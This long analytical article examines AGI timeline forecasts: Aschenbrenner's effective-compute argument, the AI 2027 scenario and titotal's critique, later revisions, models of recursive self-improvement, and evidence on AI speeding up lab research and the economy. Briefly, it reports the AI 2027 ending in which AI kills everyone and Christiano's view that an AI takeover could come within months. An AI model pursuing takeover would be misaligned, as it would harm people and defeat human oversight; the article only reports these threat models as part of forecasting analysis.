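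A robot would provide convincing evidence for his view if it were told only to clear the table in a kitchen it had never seen, and worked out the steps without practising there. It would have to do this clearly better than a robot policy built on a language model with a similar amount of robot data. A world model that made long plans in a field with no physical objects, such as running a business, would be even stronger evidence, because language-model agents are already strong in such fields.

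If a robot using a policy built on a language model cleared the table first, LeCun could still say that a world model would have needed less data. But if AMI Labs' products in 2031 relied on a language model to choose goals and divide up the work, his method would look more like a useful component than a replacement for language models. A robot that succeeded with a JEPA model wouldn't prove him right about office work.

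## Why do other former insiders expect AGI within a few years?

Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's forecasts could come true long before a robot can clear a table, because both men expect AI to take over AI research first, and researchers do nearly all of that work on computers. The automated researchers would then find whatever AI still lacks, including better ways to learn. Aschenbrenner based his date on extending a few trends. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a detailed story about the next few years and built a model to estimate when its first big event would happen.

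### Counting powers of ten

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models as smart as experts that could replace remote workers. This standard is at least as demanding as Karpathy's intern standard, but Aschenbrenner expected AI to meet it about eight years sooner.

His measure of progress is effective compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation, he counts that as a tenfold increase, just as if the lab had bought ten times as many chips. Because the two factors multiply, their powers of ten add up:

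log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

*Situational Awareness* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), the abstract of a talk he gave that September, estimates that each factor grows about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, each factor would grow 100-fold over four years, and effective compute would grow 10,000-fold.

The increase over the four years from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 was larger, about five powers of ten according to a set of notes on *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner compared the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. His yearly rates give only four powers of ten for the second jump, a tenth of the first increase. According to an abstract of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, he expected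 between three and six powers of ten (1,000-fold to a million-fold), a range that includes both figures.

He also expected progress from "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using its abilities. Long-term memory, tools and more time to think would turn a chatbot into an agent. *Tracking AI Progress* reproduces his table for thinking time, in which hundreds of tokens correspond to a few minutes of his own work, tens of thousands to half a working day, and millions to several months.

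Aschenbrenner was right about the direction of progress. Models now reason at length before they answer, and coding agents use tools for hours. But agents have done much less work per token than his table implied. Ord guessed in 2025 that an agent might need a million tokens for a task that takes a person 90 minutes. If "several months" in Aschenbrenner's table means at least two, or about 320 working hours, the table implied more than 200 times as much work per token as Ord's guess. Memory, the limitation that matters most to the skeptics, has also improved less than tool use.

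The weak premise in Aschenbrenner's argument is that equal steps in effective compute bring equal steps in ability. He based it on only one earlier jump, which he described in school ages that nobody can measure in a model. His forecast fits the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 well if ability means exam performance, but it fits less well if ability means the work an employer would trust a person of the corresponding age to do, since OpenAI's agents working alone still failed at more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. Sutskever effectively rejects the premise when he says that another hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform everything. Aschenbrenner did acknowledge that labs might run short of data and need new algorithms to compensate.

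His forecast runs until the end of 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. He thought AGI's most important consequence might be that it could automate AI research, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. Kokotajlo's group centred its forecast on this feedback loop.

### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company first develops an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and with its help builds one that also surpasses its best researchers, including at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"). Copies of the automated researcher then improve AI until it becomes superintelligent. The steps from automated coding to superintelligence take place during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI eventually kills everyone, and a more hopeful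 one in which the company slows down.

Automated coding alone wouldn't be enough for this. If coding takes up half the time of a research project, an infinitely fast coder only doubles the project's speed, because the other half takes as long as before. The scenario depends on AI taking over the remaining work soon afterwards, especially deciding what to try.

Much of the modelling behind AI 2027 concerns the date of its first step, the arrival of a superhuman coder. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for such a coder. The other predicts when AI will reach its likely highest score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each difference between those tasks and real engineering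 work, such as the size of a company's codebase.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance and keep finding new ones after AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from AGI, with the concession that people had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Results on ARC-AGI partly support the critic, because models that had nearly mastered its grid puzzles scored under 1% on its first games.

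Three forecasters or groups ran the second method with their own estimates, then adjusted the result for things the model left out. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives their medians, with 80% ranges for the adjusted dates.

| Forecaster | Model's median | Adjusted median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
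| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines with Kokotajlo's group, added about a year because governments might intervene, a leading lab might stumble, or the labs might prioritize something other than building a superhuman coder.

None of these adjusted medians is 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In November 2025, he and his co-authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less than that, and the years up to and including 2027 a total of 30%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is later because there is a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. Headlines about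 a prediction for 2027 left out this distinction, though the authors' own title also emphasized that year.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long technical criticism of the model's code and reasoning. Much of it concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

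For example, suppose an agent's time horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite after 40 months.

The agent's present ability hardly affects the date either. If every doubling took four months, an agent that starts with one-minute tasks would reach tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) about 24 months later than one that starts with hour-long tasks. On the superexponential curve, it would be only about 6 months behind. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the chosen shape of the curve.

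There are reasons to expect some acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project, and an AI that could do everything people can do wouldn't have a finite horizon at all. But titotal found the authors' arguments for their curve unconvincing and thought the version they called exponential didn't grow exponentially. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to his article, agrees with much of this. Its author had already tried the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, but still defended using imperfect models.

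Kokotajlo's group accepted several of titotal's points. They admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that leaving out RE-Bench might be better. Lifland's updated model produced somewhat later dates but still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. titotal said most of his objections also applied to the new model. Lifland's side replied that the new model was still the least bad one they knew of, and asked titotal what he would use instead.

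That answer is reasonable for someone who has to plan around some date, but the least bad model may still be too weak to distinguish 2028 from 2035. By August 2026, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, had moved closer to titotal's position. It wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would, and that different views on superexponential growth led to vastly different predictions. Lifland added that he was glad he had overridden the old model's forecast of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, because his own forecast of 2030 now looked more accurate to him.

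### FutureSearch looks back

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) appeared shortly after Karpathy's October interview. FutureSearch had helped make the original forecast, so it wasn't a complete outsider, but its predicted timeline had been about three times as long as the others'. One of its reasons was that labs might prioritize selling products over using their best AI for research.

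FutureSearch found that Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents and using them heavily in its own work. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its video app Sora, Google DeepMind hadn't changed much, and neither xAI nor Meta seemed to be pursuing faster research. FutureSearch took this as weak evidence for its slower forecast. It also thought that Anthropic, as the most safety-conscious of the companies, might slow down if it got ahead.

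The argument about products weakened in 2026 because coding agents sold very well, so a lab could now pursue revenue and faster research with the same product. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

FutureSearch also recorded how the others had revised their forecasts during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2029. Lifland's median was about 2032, though he gave a 15% to 20% chance of AGI by 2027. Jurkovic's forecast for AI that could automate more than 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 had moved from about three years away to about four. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch thought Karpathy had made a better case against short timelines than FutureSearch had, but his own view was still closer to that of the San Francisco party-goers than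 to Karpathy's.

### Where the 2034 date came from

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's group published a new model and switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. They define it as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how two authors' medians have moved since *AI 2027*. The rows use different milestones, so not all the dates are directly comparable.

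| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | 2029 | About 2032 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

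In January 2026, the new model prompted many headlines about a delay. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence, without identifying which author's median the dates came from. Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's timelines had extended past 2027 from the start.

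On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the story, incorrectly reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, and his median for AGI had been 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. The story was also nine months old, and by October he had revised his forecast twice, both times to an earlier date.

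### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. They concluded in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's speed and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the speed, takeoff would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and the superintelligence predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff to cause further delay, unless AI made up for it.

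They got the 65% by grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups. Taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The average also obscures a large shortfall in how much AI was speeding up AI research, which the whole scenario depends on. They estimated that this speedup was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, partly because they now thought AI had been less helpful in early 2025 than they had assumed. Benchmarks, data centres and revenue were much closer to the predictions, but none of these speeds up research by itself.

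They later put the overall figure higher, at about 75% in July and roughly 70% to 90% in August. They considered the early 2026 section on coding automation very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. China's government hadn't merged its AI companies into one project as the scenario described, and the leading labs' security wasn't as good as OpenBrain's. The scenario did correctly place the best Chinese models about half a year behind.

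A single speed for the whole scenario is a crude forecasting tool, because a company can buy chips on schedule and still need ten years to automate research taste. The grading is more useful for checking whether the world has moved in a different direction from the scenario, and so far it mostly hasn't.

### Earlier again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Because of new METR results, they shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder must succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. A good part of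 his revision therefore came from a judgment about the target, which METR's data couldn't settle.

The August revision relied less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which coding is fully automated and D the doubling time, the wait is:

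D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The result is quite sensitive to the uplift, u. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029.

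The group's full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo forecast November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range was wider, from June 2027 to October 2070, because he gave more weight to mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029.

Kokotajlo said he was struck that three methods, using uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same answer. The agreement would be stronger evidence if independent people had chosen the inputs, but he chose them all himself, and he and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also said their dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them hadn't assumed this before, which makes the August dates harder to compare with earlier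 ones.

### The November revision

A much larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mainly because of AI. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

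Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Lifland had expected an easier milestone, the automated coder, in 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

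They used several methods to estimate the date. One extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, which reached the required level in July or September 2027. Another extrapolated the uplift that employees report and gave mid-2028. A third kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring the futures to match the forecasters' lower estimate for May, 1.2 times, pushed that date back.

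Only a few futures could pass that filter. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the fastest of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. A model that gives something such a low probability may have the wrong structure, and the few futures that match could do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the mistake but didn't reach a firm conclusion. Several of their methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so agreement between those methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

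Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought much of the shift made up for earlier reluctance to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause.

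Naam drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the slower growth he had found in OpenAI's real work, along with data from Google, contradicts influential forecasts implying that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. Both he and METR could be right for now, because he was writing about the length of tasks and METR about the speed of model improvement. A lab could be getting better models twice as fast and still be far from one that works alone for a month. But if faster improvement is supposed to produce an automated researcher within a year, they can't both be right for long.

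### Can AI research supply what AI still lacks?

Kokotajlo discussed this with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said their main disagreement was about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself without needing many more chips or much new outside data. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

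Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. For example, the first round of research might take a year, and each round might produce AI that works twice as fast as before. If each round requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. METR's report suggests that AI has begun to speed up the work, but it can't measure how much harder the next improvements will be. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow every round further.

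Both camps accept that today's models don't retain what they learn from their work and aren't yet as good as the best researchers at deciding what to study. Kokotajlo told Patel that the models' inefficient use of data and similar limitations "will melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research. He thinks ordinary progress in coding and research taste will be enough to start that process, and that AI labour will then solve the remaining problems. Karpathy also thinks the missing abilities can be added, but in 2025 he expected this to take people about ten years, partly because he didn't expect AI to help much. Sutskever and Sutton think the labs' method is the problem, so in their view more labour would help only if it found a different one. The camps therefore disagree about whether AI can become a good researcher while it still lacks the abilities that its research is supposed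 to provide.

Autoresearch is a small example in Kokotajlo's favour. An agent that couldn't change its own weights still found improvements that Karpathy had missed. But it got a score every five minutes showing whether a change had worked, and nobody has such a score for a new way of learning, which might take months to test. If researchers can break the search for one into many quick experiments, Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast is plausible. If the search depends on judgment that people acquire over years of failed projects, a lab could automate nearly all of its coding and still wait a long time for the idea it needs. Erdil doubts that AI will soon start rapidly speeding up its own development, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040, five years after the end of Karpathy's decade.

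## Has AI begun to speed up research and the economy?

Kokotajlo expects AI to fix its own remaining weaknesses within a year or two. If it does, the economy should change soon afterwards. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he instead expected AI to automate work gradually and economic growth to stay at about 2% a year.

### Why Karpathy expects 2%

Karpathy looked for signs of AI in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, and couldn't find any. He couldn't find computers or mobile phones either, though he considered both transformative. He argued that such technologies improve and spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same steady curve. The first iPhone, for example, didn't have an App Store. He expects AI's effects to average out too, because he sees AI as a new kind of computer program.

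Karpathy takes the same view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He considers an engineer using Claude to build the next language model "business as usual", because programmers have used software to write software for decades. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, were an early form of automation, and search engines and autocomplete came later.

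Patel replied that AGI would be different because it would be labour itself. Start-up founders always say they need more talented people, and AGI might supply billions of them. They would find their own place in the economy, as skilled immigrants do when they find jobs or start companies. Patel also said that growth rates have changed before, rising from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen have had decades of growth above 10%.

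Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over calculations that people used to do for a living. He was suspicious of economic records from before the Industrial Revolution, and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a machine that could do everything. Patel said he wasn't, because no single invention had sped up growth in the 1800s either. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are Patel's weaker precedents, since they were catching up with richer places and could copy existing technology.

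At 2% annual growth, as one of the two predictions has it, an economy doubles in 35 years. At 20%, the figure Patel had in mind, it doubles in 3.8 years and is nearly 600 times its original size after 35.

Some of this disagreement is about how much of the economy AI can reach. Suppose that over ten years AI took over all remote work at no cost, and the displaced workers became just as productive in other jobs. If remote work is 10% to 20% of the economy, as Karpathy guesses, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.9 to 1/0.8, which adds only 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points a year to growth. Mowshowitz's estimate that knowledge work is 75% of economic value gives a factor of 1/0.25 = 4, or about 15 points a year. This crude calculation leaves out what Patel cares about most, that the new workers would invent things that make everyone else more productive. But it shows that Karpathy can expect capable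 digital workers by 2035 and still not expect 20% growth.

Karpathy's evidence from GDP is weaker than it sounds, because growth might have fallen well below 2% without computers. In that case, computers had a large effect that would not show up in a steady growth rate. Karpathy agreed when Patel suggested that AI might keep growth at 2%, as the internet had. His prediction is therefore hard to use as a test of AI, since 2% growth in 2032 could mean that AI had contributed almost none of that growth or almost all of it.

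### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Predictions of shorter timelines start with AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters about a milder acceleration, in which the growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8%.

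The two camps define recursive self-improvement differently. METR (2026) lists Karpathy, Patel and Elon Musk among those who use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Karpathy is right that self-improvement in his sense began with compilers, but this doesn't show how strong the feedback is now.

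Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate its strength. Three of the nine economists have posts at METR or Epoch AI, another research organisation that tracks AI progress. They ask when an acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if the labs stopped adding people and chips. A better algorithm gives a lab a more capable model, the model adds to the lab's research effort, and the extra effort produces further improvements in the algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

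r × c × w > 1

Here r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The gain in capability from better algorithms is c. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate a gain of 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index is w, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

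To estimate w, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, this fourfold gain gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point, so the product of the three numbers is about 0.56.

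A product below 1 still allows a large speed-up. In this model, if the three numbers stay constant, feedback of 0.56 eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback, given the same growth in people and chips. So METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 is compatible with a feedback loop that would fade if the company stopped growing.

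But the calculation could easily come out differently. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate for w. They also think a point of capability adds more now than it did in 2025, so an average over 16 points would understate the current w. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, w would already be at the 15% threshold. However, they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make w only 2% to 4%.

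They also expect bursts of progress that die down. If the code that runs on a lab's chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Some better algorithms help only when a lab trains a larger model, which takes more chips. Lambert expects this sort of friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, though he still thinks it will bring momentous changes within a few years. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the more agents and computing power a lab uses on a problem, the more effort it duplicates and wastes.

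*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. A disease that has just passed that point still infects few people, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone noticed an acceleration. A lab can also progress quickly with weak feedback if it buys enough chips.

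### What the labs have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Epoch's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts of the task under close direction or had a greater role, but Anthropic found no area where it worked fully autonomously.

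Anthropic also used Claude for much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into several hundred types. One Claude model then investigated how staff carried out each type, and another rated how automated it was. The models could overstate Claude's contribution, or miss work that people do in conversation and never write down.

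An increase from 1% to 26% in six months is impressive even if the ratings are somewhat off, but it doesn't measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because someone has to check its work. Anthropic said in September that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. METR, an outside organization, later estimated about a doubling, but its estimate was very uncertain.

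OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is less demanding than Karpathy's forecast, which was for an intern he would hire in place of a person and was still nine years away. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

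By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends six hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds something. OpenAI reported that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025. It warned that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these numbers.

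Anthropic's figures show that a large gain in code output can lead to a much smaller gain in model improvement. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They felt about four times as productive, and METR's central estimate for the improvement of the models is a factor of two. The comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ, but slow code review is a plausible explanation for the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the bottleneck because people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

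Choosing what to research may be the hardest step to automate. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the staff half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

There are few outside checks on what the labs report about themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is too thin to forecast where automated research is heading, and that nearly all of that evidence is what companies choose to release.

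### What has reached the rest of the economy?

AI adoption has been steady but not explosive. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That is less than half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, which would fit easily within Karpathy's steady curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic expects far more and sees itself on a path where 100 people could do the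 work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Executives may be bad at predicting the effects of a technology that most of them haven't yet used seriously, but Anthropic sells that technology and so has a commercial interest in predicting large gains.

AI may already be affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. If AI caused the gap, this supports Patel's argument about labour, because firms are using AI in place of junior staff. But a firm that produces the same amount with fewer graduates adds to growth only if the graduates it no longer employs find productive work elsewhere.

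The strongest economic evidence for the faster camp is revenue growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He likes revenue as a measure because it is harder to game than a benchmark.

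Very fast growth in a small industry can barely register in GDP at first. If an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and quadruples every year without displacing other spending, it adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 4.8 in the third. No industry could grow like that for long, but an economist who checked after the first year would have found almost no effect. GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free or cheap products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth much more to consumers than companies earn from them.

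Many economists consider a much larger change possible. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter in July asking governments to study AI's likely effects before it causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signatories included Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu.

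### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who works outside the labs, has developed a more careful version of Karpathy's argument. He and Sayash Kapoor set it out in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. He calls it "normal" because he expects it to change the economy the way electricity did. Scientists first discovered how electricity worked, then inventors turned it into useful products, and businesses had to adapt before they got much benefit. A better AI model speeds up only part of that process.

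This fits the survey data well. A firm can buy access to a new model in an afternoon, but may take years to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes and to reorganise jobs around it. Narayanan therefore doubts that any milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people contributing judgment and taste that complement AI's abilities.

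Narayanan considers his framework correct unless something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Karpathy makes no such exception and sees self-improvement as part of the ordinary trend. If METR is right that a lab's models started improving about twice as fast within a year or so, Narayanan's caution looks wiser than Karpathy's confidence that progress will stay smooth.

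The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also consistent with Patel's view. Growth rose tenfold in that period, according to Patel's figures, even though each invention spread slowly. Growth can therefore rise a lot even when individual firms are slow to adopt new things, if enough firms are adopting enough of them at once.

### Could research speed up on its own?

For now, the economic evidence favours Karpathy, since most firms report little effect from AI and adoption is growing slowly. But at the labs, AI seems to be speeding up AI research by more than he expected in 2025, which favours his opponents in that respect. The lab evidence doesn't yet support the prediction that years of progress will fit into months, because the best available calculation puts the feedback from AI-assisted research below the level at which it would sustain itself, though not by a safe margin.

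These findings don't contradict each other. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then improves the algorithms further, and this loop can run without customers. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help a lab improve its algorithms from the broad ones that most businesses need. An AI could become superb at optimising training code, where a computer can score each attempt, and remain mediocre at managing a supply chain. Research would then accelerate while GDP barely moved. An accounting firm that still doesn't use AI in 2028 would therefore be very weak evidence about what the newest model can do.

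Slow adoption could still hold the labs back by limiting their funding. They need ever more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what the labs spend. That funding could end quickly if investors stopped believing in future profits. Local opposition is also a constraint, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

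A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is only trying to improve a benchmark score and happens to find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while it works. Karpathy thought people would take about a decade to build that ability. With such an algorithm, businesses could have an agent that learns their work as a new employee does, and they might no longer need to do much of the reorganising that slows adoption today.

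## How much weight does a former insider's forecast deserve?

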